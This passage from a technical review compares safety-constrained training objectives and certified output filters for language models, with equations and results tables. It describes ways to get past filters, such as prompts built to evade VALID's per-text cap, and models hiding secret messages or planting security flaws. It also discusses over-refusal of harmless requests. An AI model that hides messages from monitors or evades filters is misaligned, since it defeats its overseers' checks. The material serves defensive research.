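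The critics' best argument is the floor on harm probability in the second worked example. When the reward model scores a fraction $m$ of the harmful outputs, weighted by reference probability, as highly as the best safe ones, training cannot bring the harm probability much below $m$ times its starting value, whatever the choice of $\beta$. A developer who starts from 1% and wants one in a billion therefore needs a reward model that makes this mistake on at most one harmful output in ten million, by the same weighting. No realistic set of human comparisons could confirm an error rate that low. A hard constraint, which would forbid harmful outputs instead of scoring them, would still need some way of recognising them. The true error rate may be low enough, but expected reward cannot show whether it is, because at these rates a model that meets the target and one that misses it have practically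 the same average reward.

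## The case for training against the tail as well as the average

A developer who accepts the case against average reward can keep preference training but change the statistic it optimizes. On this view, rare harmful outputs persist because good outputs offset them in the average, so a constraint that gives bad outputs more weight, or stops good ones from offsetting them, would fix the objective. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several such constraints, ranging from a limit on average harmfulness to a penalty that applies only to harmful outputs.

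### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced, keeps the RLHF objective and adds one condition on the cost model's score $C(x,y)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d.$$

The limit $d$ is usually zero. The algorithm gives cost a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ and trains the model with PPO on the combined score $r - \lambda C$. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost of recent outputs exceeds the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

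For a fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary RLHF with a different reward, so the exact solution has the same form as before. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constraint makes penalized outputs less likely but does not rule any of them out. It also applies the same penalty weight across the whole training set, so the penalty is no stronger on prompts where the model does badly.

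Liu and colleagues use this solution to avoid reinforcement learning. In their method, constrained DPO, they fix a value of $\lambda$, score the answers in an existing dataset by $r - \lambda C$, draw new preferences from those scores and run DPO on them. They then measure the average cost and adjust $\lambda$. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and sampled five answers to each prompt.

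| Training | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF (a published model) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

If the limit on average cost is zero, the last model in the table is the best, because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the limit. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of its answers have a positive cost. The objective encourages this, because where riskier answers earn more reward, optimisation raises the average cost to the limit.

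A model whose average cost ends up far below the limit does better. In an evaluation by Peng and colleagues, Safe RLHF lowered the average cost of Alpaca-7B's answers from 6.24 to −12.50 and the share with a positive cost from 56% to 9%. Average reward fell by 0.71.

The cost model itself can be wrong. Safe RLHF trains it on both comparisons of which answer is more harmful and labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that $k$ answers to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. The comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and give an answer labelled safe a positive cost just because other safe answers are safer. The paper constructs an example where five answers are enough for this to happen. It also reports that Safe RLHF's cost model marked as unsafe a reply that told a novelist one can't realistically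 pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

Pandit and colleagues remedy this with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels and a new penalty, $\lambda \max(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0)$. They prove that if the fixed weight $\lambda$ is large enough relative to the largest possible reward, the best model's average cost exceeds the limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. This is still a limit on an average, despite the word "certifiable". They write that the objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", which they chose because they expected a limit on every sample to make training brittle.

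### High confidence in the average

Safe RLHF estimates average cost from samples, and a lucky sample can make an unsafe model look compliant. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* with HC-RLHF, which divides the prompts into two sets.

On the first set it trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below a threshold $\tau$. On the second set, which training never touches, it runs a statistical test. With $m$ sampled costs, mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes if

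$$\bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \le \tau,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of the method returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. If costs are bounded, a different inequality can remove the need for the first assumption. The second is harder to drop because users may rephrase requests to evade detection, as the paper acknowledges.

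The probability $\delta$ is the chance that the whole procedure approves a model whose average cost is too high, not the chance that an approved model produces a harmful output. A model with the same average cost and spread as constrained DPO at $\lambda = 0.4$ would pass a test on 4,000 prompts with $\delta = 0.1$, because the added margin is about $1.28 \times 16.7/\sqrt{4000} = 0.34$ and the upper bound is therefore −0.24. The test would be right about the average, although about half of the model's answers might be harmful.

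Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, at $\delta = 0.1$, and it never returned a model whose average cost was too high. A method that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs, so the result is consistent with the theorem but can't confirm a failure rate much lower than 10%. In single runs at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

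The extra caution did not reduce measured helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of Llama 3.2-3B on 100 test prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF version more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

### Training on the worst share of outputs

CVaR, the average over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of cases, measures the tail directly. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adds it to RLHF with a single reward model and no cost model. Each training step samples one output for each prompt in a batch, ranks the outputs by reward, keeps the lowest-scoring $\alpha$ fraction and runs PPO on those. Training starts with full batches and gradually discards more of the good outputs, because a model trained only on its failures from the start would have few successes to learn from.

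The experiments used GPT-2, a small and old model, on three tasks: finishing film reviews positively, and continuing two kinds of toxic text without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after standard RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse model also scored better on the worst prompts in both toxicity tasks. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary positive reviews was slightly worse, rising from 44.3 to 47.4. With GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the sentiment score improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

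Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the model's performance on the prompts with the worst scores, so these results concern difficult prompts rather than unlikely outputs. The training step also emphasizes difficult prompts. It ranks outputs from different prompts together, so the ones it keeps will mostly be typical answers to hard prompts, and it has no way to find the one bad answer in a thousand to an easy prompt.

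Even a version that ranked many outputs for the same prompt would have trouble with rare events. CVaR at level $\alpha$ multiplies the weight of everything in the tail by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is a factor of 20, so an output with probability one in a million goes from one millionth of the objective's weight to 20 millionths. The other outputs in the tail are together about 50,000 times as common.

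Sampling is a worse obstacle than weighting. A one-in-a-million output appears in about one of every 2,000 batches of 512, so a run of 1,000 batches has a 60% chance of never producing it. When it appears, it will be one of the 26 outputs the algorithm keeps and will get a useful share of that update. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million would give the output all the weight, but each batch would then need about a million samples to contain one on average.

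A sampler that seeks out bad cases would help. Greenberg and colleagues' earlier method for risk-averse reinforcement learning included a component that sampled difficult conditions more often. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted that method's gradual schedule for language models, but their version draws outputs from the current model in the ordinary way.

A limit on CVaR would still allow some harm. With the earlier costs of −1 for safe outputs and +5 for harmful ones, a limit of zero at $\alpha = 0.05$ allows a harm probability of up to 0.8%. Chaudhary and colleagues and their successors maximise CVaR without imposing such a limit, so their methods do not guarantee any particular level of CVaR.

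### One model for many risk levels

The method of Chaudhary and colleagues fixes $\alpha$ before training. The 2026 successor by Liu and colleagues, risk-conditioned RLHF, gives $\alpha$ to the model as an extra input, so that an operator can ask for more or less caution without retraining. Its objective averages over risk levels as well as prompts:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y;\alpha))\big], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \alpha),$$

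where $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty for one output. Instead of ranking a batch, a second small network learns the threshold at which the worst $\alpha$ fraction begins for each prompt. An output above the threshold counts as if it were exactly at it, and each point below the threshold counts $1/\alpha$ times. Excellent outputs therefore earn no extra credit. A further network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to its parameters.

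The researchers trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and evaluated it at values in between. On prompts from Safe RLHF, they measured harmlessness as the negative of cost, so higher is better.

| Model | Worst 20% of outputs | Worst 80% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
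| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The clearest evidence that the choice of statistic matters is that training on nearly the whole distribution left the worst fifth of outputs about three points worse than training on the worst tenth, while the two models were nearly equal on the broader average. In the film-review task, training on the worst tenth appeared to lower the broader average. The model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of outputs, compared with 0.89 for the model trained at $\alpha = 0.9$, though results varied a lot between runs.

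None of these levels is small enough to isolate rare events. A score of 8.5 on the worst fifth would result if 1% of all outputs were harmful at a cost of 10 and the other 19% in the tail had a cost of −9.5. One of the theorems shows that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, and another bounds how much performance can fall at risk levels between those used in training, but none of them limits harm. Liu and colleagues leave open how an operator should choose $\alpha$, and they also recommend external safety filters and human oversight for medical, legal and emergency uses.

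### Comparing whole cost distributions

CVaR still summarises the tail in one number. RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, starts from a comparison of entire distributions. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the model's outputs do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.99)$ marks the start of the worst 1%. The trained model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if

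$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If this first-order stochastic dominance held, the trained model would exceed any given level of cost no more often than the reference model does. This is a strong comparison, but it is relative to a reference model that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time in RAD's experiment. The cost distribution also pools all prompts, so the trained model could do worse than the reference model on some prompts if it did better on others.

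Dominance is hard to optimise, so Chittepu and colleagues substitute a requirement on the total improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the quantiles, $\int w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$, where the weights $w(q)$ set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights give the average cost, weights concentrated on the worst $\alpha$ fraction give CVaR, and other increasing weights give other members of the family.

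During training, the algorithm samples outputs from both models, scores them and estimates quantiles from the scores. It then treats the integral as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move one set of scores onto the other with the smallest total penalty, when only moves in one direction are penalized. A small smoothing term makes the result differentiable, and a policy-gradient method uses it to adjust the model. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier rises or falls to enforce the constraint.

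The substitute can miss harm in the tail because it adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained model got better and ignores the quantiles where it got worse. Suppose every output of the reference model has a cost of 0, while the trained model's outputs have a cost of −11 in 99% of draws and +50 in the other 1%. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10.89, which meets a requirement of $\kappa = 10$ even though the cost of the worst 1% of outputs has risen by 50 points.

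Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate "does not by itself certify" dominance. They prove that the trained model's spectral risk is at most the reference model's, minus $\kappa$, plus the weighted total of the places where the trained model got worse. This guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ only if that total is zero. They say that it typically approaches zero during training, but their main results report only the improvement minus the deterioration.

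They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF, setting its average-cost limit to −10 to make the demands similar. The table shows the share of answers to BeaverTails prompts that the cost model scored as safe. It also shows how the models compared with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the less harmful answer.

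| Training | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |
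| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |

Two of RAD's seven versions were less safe on average than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer than the baselines. One of the two was the equal-weights version, which suggests that the gains came from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing distributions. The CVaR version cut the unsafe share from 7% to 3%. On HarmBench, its lead over Safe RLHF was smaller than the variation between training runs, while the power version's lead was clearer. Most of the improvement over the reference model came from having a cost constraint at all.

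Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version's emphasis on the tail lowered tail risk but raised the average cost, and its answers won fewer comparisons scored by the reward model. The single-quantile and linear versions were also less helpful, while the other four roughly matched Safe RLHF.

The weights also do not emphasize the extreme tail much more than CVaR does. Linear weights, $w(q) = 2q$, at most double the influence of the worst outputs, and power weights, $(1+\lambda)q^\lambda$, multiply it by at most $1+\lambda$. An estimate from sampled quantiles also provides no information about outputs missing from the sample.

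### Stopping safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) changes the values that are averaged. In a two-prompt example by Peng and colleagues, the answers have costs of −10 and 5. Making the first answer even safer, at −20, would lower the ordinary average from −2.5 to −7.5 without changing the harmful answer.

RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$, before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and only improving the second answer can lower that average. Pandit and colleagues also take a positive part, but they do so after averaging, which gives $\max(-2.5,\, 0) = 0$ and therefore no penalty.

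The full objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[C^+(x,y)].$$

If $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$ is above zero, maximising over $\lambda$ makes the penalty infinite, so only a model with $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0$ has a finite value. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that the problem is equivalent to requiring that every output the model can sample for any training prompt has a cost of at most zero.

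If the average of $C^+$ is zero, a sampled output meets the constraint with probability 1. $C^+$ is never negative, so nothing can cancel a positive value. If outputs with a cost above 0.01 had a combined probability $p$, the average would be at least $0.01p$, so an average of zero forces $p$ to be zero. The same argument works for any threshold above zero. It does not show whether a softmax model can attain an average of zero.

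A constraint that holds $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$ at exactly zero covers every training prompt, but one that allows even slightly more than zero limits only the average. Suppose the training set has 10,000 equally likely prompts and $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0.001$. At most 0.1% of outputs can have a cost of 1 or more, but the whole average could come from a single prompt that the model answers at a cost of 10 every time.

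In practice, RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe outputs. It increases reward alone for the safe outputs and balances reward against cost for the unsafe ones. After each batch, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the average of $C^+$ and never shrinks. Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$ to keep training under control, but the equivalence no longer holds when $\lambda$ is finite. The optimum is then the exponential solution again, with $\lambda C^+$ in place of $\lambda C$.

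At $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an output with a cost of 5 becomes about 500 million times less likely relative to a safe output of equal reward. An output with a cost of 0.1 becomes only 1.5 times less likely, and a harmful output that the cost model misclassifies as safe gets no penalty. Rare outputs also remain a problem, because one with a cost of 5 and a probability of one in a million adds only 0.000005 to the average of $C^+$ and can raise $\lambda$ only in a batch that contains it.

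The measured gains are nevertheless the largest in this group.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO was safer than Safe RLHF by both measures and did not reduce average reward. SACPO, a DPO-based method with an average-cost constraint, gained more reward on Llama (+2.90), but only 54% of its answers were safe. The GPT-4 tests and the cost model used largely different prompts, so the gap between the two safety columns does not measure disagreement between judges. Either way, an unsafe-answer rate of 4%, let alone 28%, is not close to the zero that the theorem requires.

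Average reward can also miss excessive caution. The main results for HC-RLHF, RAD and RePO do not count refusals of innocent requests. RePO could be especially prone to excessive caution, because a safe reply wrongly flagged as unsafe, such as the one about the locksmith, adds to the penalty, and no other safe answer can offset it.

### Uncertainty about the score

All these constraints depend on the scores being right. A related line of work makes the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives an answer a lower score when the score is uncertain. For instance, developers can train several reward models and use the average of their scores, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

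Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a single output as a distribution $p(r \mid x,y)$ and let an imagined adversary shift it towards low values, at a price proportional to the KL divergence from the original. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

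The pessimistic score approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −4. The average is 0, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the pessimistic score is −3.2, so the two low scores largely determine the result.

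Such a rule could lower the minimum level of harm that scoring errors create, since the other reward models may not overrate a harmful text that one of them overrates. It cannot help when they all make the same mistake, and Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that models in an ensemble do share failures. Their own work is theoretical, and they did not train a language model. The tail in their rule also describes uncertainty about how good one output is, while the tail in CVaR describes how bad the model's outputs can be. They then use the pessimistic score in the usual KL-penalised objective, which still leaves every output possible.

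### When a policy can control its tail

For a better objective to help, good behaviour must also be achievable. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) examined when training can bring the worst cases within a safety budget without ruining performance. They tested simulated robots with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode, and called a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes stayed within that budget.

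Five standard algorithms that limit average cost all failed this test on three navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of episodes incurred 4.4 to 18.2 times the budgeted cost. The researchers then tried four stronger families of constraints, including ones that tracked CVaR, on navigation among dense hazards. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped completing the task, and the tail remained unsafe.

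Results were different on tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A method with a CVaR penalty was tail-safe in every training run on three of four such tasks. In ablations on two of those three, a version with a penalty on average cost was also tail-safe. Ordinary average-cost training with a stricter target also succeeded in single runs. So a tail objective was not necessary where the tail could be controlled.

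Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were the norm in the running tasks, but in one navigation task only 7% of episodes were safe, so at most 7% could be both. They prove no theorem and call the pattern an empirical association, "not a necessary or sufficient condition". At least one method controlled the tail on each running task, but none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

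The paper does not test language models, and the analogy to them is loose. Its robots always took the policy's average action during evaluation, so the variation came largely from each episode's starting conditions, which are more like different prompts than repeated samples from one prompt. A language model can also refuse, and refusing an openly dangerous request is both safe and well rated, so such requests resemble the running tasks. Requests whose useful and harmful answers share most of their content may be closer to navigation. For those requests, a stricter tail constraint could produce many unhelpful answers before it eliminates the harmful ones.

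## The case for placing the guarantee outside training

Whether training optimizes the average reward or the tail, the result is a softmax model that can still produce any text. Some researchers therefore leave the model unchanged and use a separate rule to release or discard each output. Ordinary output filters also do this, but developers know their error rates only from tests, whereas the methods in this section come with proofs.

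In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue for a rule that estimates the risk of each candidate output just before release and rejects the output if the risk is too high, because nobody can test a system on every pair of request and output. Several theories of the world may fit the data but imply different risks, so the rule cautiously uses the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.02, so the rule takes the third theory's 40% as its estimate, although the weighted average is only about 2.3%.

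Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent data, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true harm probability, provided that the true theory started with a nonzero probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is needed, and turning it into a working safeguard remains an open problem. Researchers have made more progress with rules that compare the probabilities of two or more language models.

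### Capping the largest ratio

Let $M$ be the system that users see, and let $Q$ be a second distribution that gives harmful texts very little probability. Suppose that

$$M(y \mid x) \le c\, Q(y) \quad \text{for every output } y.$$

Summing this bound over the set $F$ of harmful outputs gives $M(F \mid x) \le c\, Q(F)$. The result holds however many outputs $F$ contains and does not require listing them. The logarithm of the largest ratio between two distributions is their Rényi divergence of order infinity.

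A cap on this ratio closes the loophole in the KL penalty. Raising an output's probability from $10^{-12}$ to 0.0001 hardly changed the KL divergence, but the ratio is 100 million, and a cap of $c = 100$ would limit its probability to $10^{-10}$. A developer could penalise the largest ratio during training, but discarding every sampled output whose ratio exceeds the cap enforces the limit exactly.

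### VALID and its guide model

Emde and colleagues use a rule of this type, called VALID, to obtain their certificates for individual texts. It suits a system with a narrow task, such as a chatbot for health questions. A capable general model $L$ generates answers, and a much smaller guide model $G$, trained from scratch on text from the permitted domain, assigns each answer $y$ a probability $G(y)$. $G$ does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot change $G(y)$ for a given text by rewording the prompt.

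The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample an answer $y$ from $L$ and count its tokens, $N$.
2. Return $y$ if $\log_2 \big(L(y \mid x)/G(y)\big) \le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise try again, up to $T$ attempts in all, and then abstain, which means returning no answer.

The theorem states that for every prompt $x$, including any that an attacker may invent,

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

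The system never returns a text that fails the test. If a text $y$ passes, then $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt returns $y$ with at most that probability. Since there are at most $T$ attempts, the system returns $y$ with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$.

The cap on the ratio of $L$'s probability to $G$'s grows with the length of the text because the ratio does too. In an example from Emde and colleagues, $L$ gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and $G$ gives it 0.05, a ratio of 2 per token. For an off-topic text, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, a ratio of 10 per token. After 20 tokens the good answer's ratio is about a million, so any fixed cap would reject long good answers or admit short off-topic ones. A cap of 4 per token, or $k = 2$, separates the two at every length.

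With these numbers and $T = 1$, an off-topic text of 20 tokens has $G(y) = 0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Its limit for any prompt is $4^{20} \times 10^{-40}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

Such a rule makes some familiar attacks counterproductive. If an attacker prompts the model to repeat "The cow drinks milk", that sentence becomes very likely under $L$, so its ratio rises above the cap and the rule rejects it. The attacker needs a prompt that makes the sentence less likely under $L$ for the rule to accept it, so the attack can never raise the sentence's probability above the limit.

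### Why limits on single texts do not limit their sum

In the same example, a system with a limit of $10^{-28}$ on each off-topic text could still go off topic every time. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt after which $L$ splits its probability equally among 40 off-topic tokens at each of 20 positions. $L$ then gives each token a probability of 0.025, and $G$ gives it 0.01 as before. The ratio is 2.5 per token, which is below the cap of 4, so the rule accepts all of these texts. Each text has a probability of about $10^{-32}$, well below the limit, but there are about $10^{32}$ of them and their probabilities add up to 1.

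The sum inequality still applies here, but its multiplier, $4^{20}$, is too large. The guide model gives these texts a total probability of about $10^{-8}$, and $4^{20}$ is about $10^{12}$, so the summed limit is about 10,000, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A lower $k$ would block this prompt, but it would also reject more good answers.

VALID provides only the fourth of the five guarantees. It does not usefully limit the probability of harm, because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with their length.

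### What VALID costs in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, and $G$ had 184 million parameters. Answers to non-medical questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, represented the forbidden set. When $k$ was set so that the rule rejected 10% of good answers, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts in each domain.

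However, the limits varied widely. For off-topic answers that $L$ generated itself, the median limit was 33 orders of magnitude below the probability that $L$ gave the text. But for a tenth of them, the limit was at least eight orders of magnitude above that probability, so the certificate added nothing for those answers.

Stricter certificates require more refusals. To certify a bound below $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic text in the medical test set, the rule had to reject 15% of good answers. Emde and colleagues also tested the system on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, and counted a question as correct only if $L$ chose the right option and the rule accepted the written answer.

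| Limit on each off-topic test text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The limit of about $10^{-9}$ suggested for a service with ten requests a second is near the end of this range where the losses are largest. The results were worse on medical questions from MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge. The score on these questions fell from 37.1% with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing, to 14.1% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

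Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections at most thresholds, while multiplying the limits by only five. Extra attempts help only if $L$ gives varied answers, because a repeated answer fails the same test again.

The guide model can be weak at the task, since it only has to distinguish permitted text from forbidden text. However, it judges topic rather than harm. Because it ignores the prompt, it would accept "Once a year" from a tax chatbot asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues also expect it to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings, and conclude that VALID probably cannot align a model. A dangerous dose and a correct one may differ by a single digit, so a medical guide model could assign both a high probability. The method is also harder to apply to a general assistant, which has no narrow domain on which to train a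 guide.

The operator also has to choose the cap. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set it from data. They start from a policy known to be safe, reweight its past outputs to estimate the losses of a newer policy, and find the largest ratio between the two policies' output probabilities that they can allow. At deployment, rejection sampling enforces that ratio. Their proof holds for finite samples and assumes nothing about how the newer policy was trained. But the method limits only the expected loss over all prompts.

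### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare several general models, so their method does not need a narrow domain. They wanted to guard against harms that inspection cannot detect, such as a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image or a security flaw it plants in a long program. Some such tricks are provably undetectable from the output alone. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal them, because the model that hid the message gives that exact image a much higher probability than other models do.

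The operator has $n$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the $n$ models at random and sample an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under all $n$ models.
3. Return $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these values, divided by the average of all $n$.

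If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $a(y)$ for the average of all $n$ probabilities and $b(y)$ for the average of the $s$ smallest. A round draws $y$ with probability $a(y)$ and accepts it with probability $b(y)/a(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability $b(y)$. Over $R$ rounds the probability is at most $R\,b(y)$. Now take the $s$ models with the lowest total probability of harm. For any single output, the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities cannot exceed the average over these particular models. Adding up over the harmful set $F$ therefore gives

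$$P(\text{harmful output}) \le R \times \text{average harm probability of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

This holds for every prompt and every set $F$, so nobody has to define harm in advance. Unlike VALID's multiplier, $R$ does not grow with the length of the text. Given a bound on the safe models' probability of harm, the theorem therefore bounds the total probability of harm, as the third guarantee requires.

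Suppose that models A and B are safe, C is not, and $s = 2$.

| Output | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer 1 | 60% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Safe answer 2 | 39.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 19.95% | 67% |
| Harmful text | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Choosing a model at random would produce the harmful text 30% of the time. Consensus sampling nearly always rejects it, because two of the three models assign it a low probability. The fifth column sums to $Z = 0.5005$, which is the chance that a round returns anything, so the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^R$.

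| Rounds, $R$ | Abstention | Harmful output | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1% |

Running more rounds reduces abstentions but increases risk. The actual risk levels off at $1/Z$ times that of the safe models, which is about twice here. Kalai and colleagues prove that a rule that never abstains cannot guarantee a multiple smaller than $1/Z$ for every possible choice of $s$ safe models.

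A small test with images used three sources. Two were ordinary samples from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12%. The conditions were also ideal, because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly.

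### Low overlap and shared failures

Different models rarely agree so well. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, then $Z$ is at least 0.1, and the abstention rate after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Getting that rate below 10% could take 22 rounds, and the risk limit would then be 22 times the safe models' average risk.

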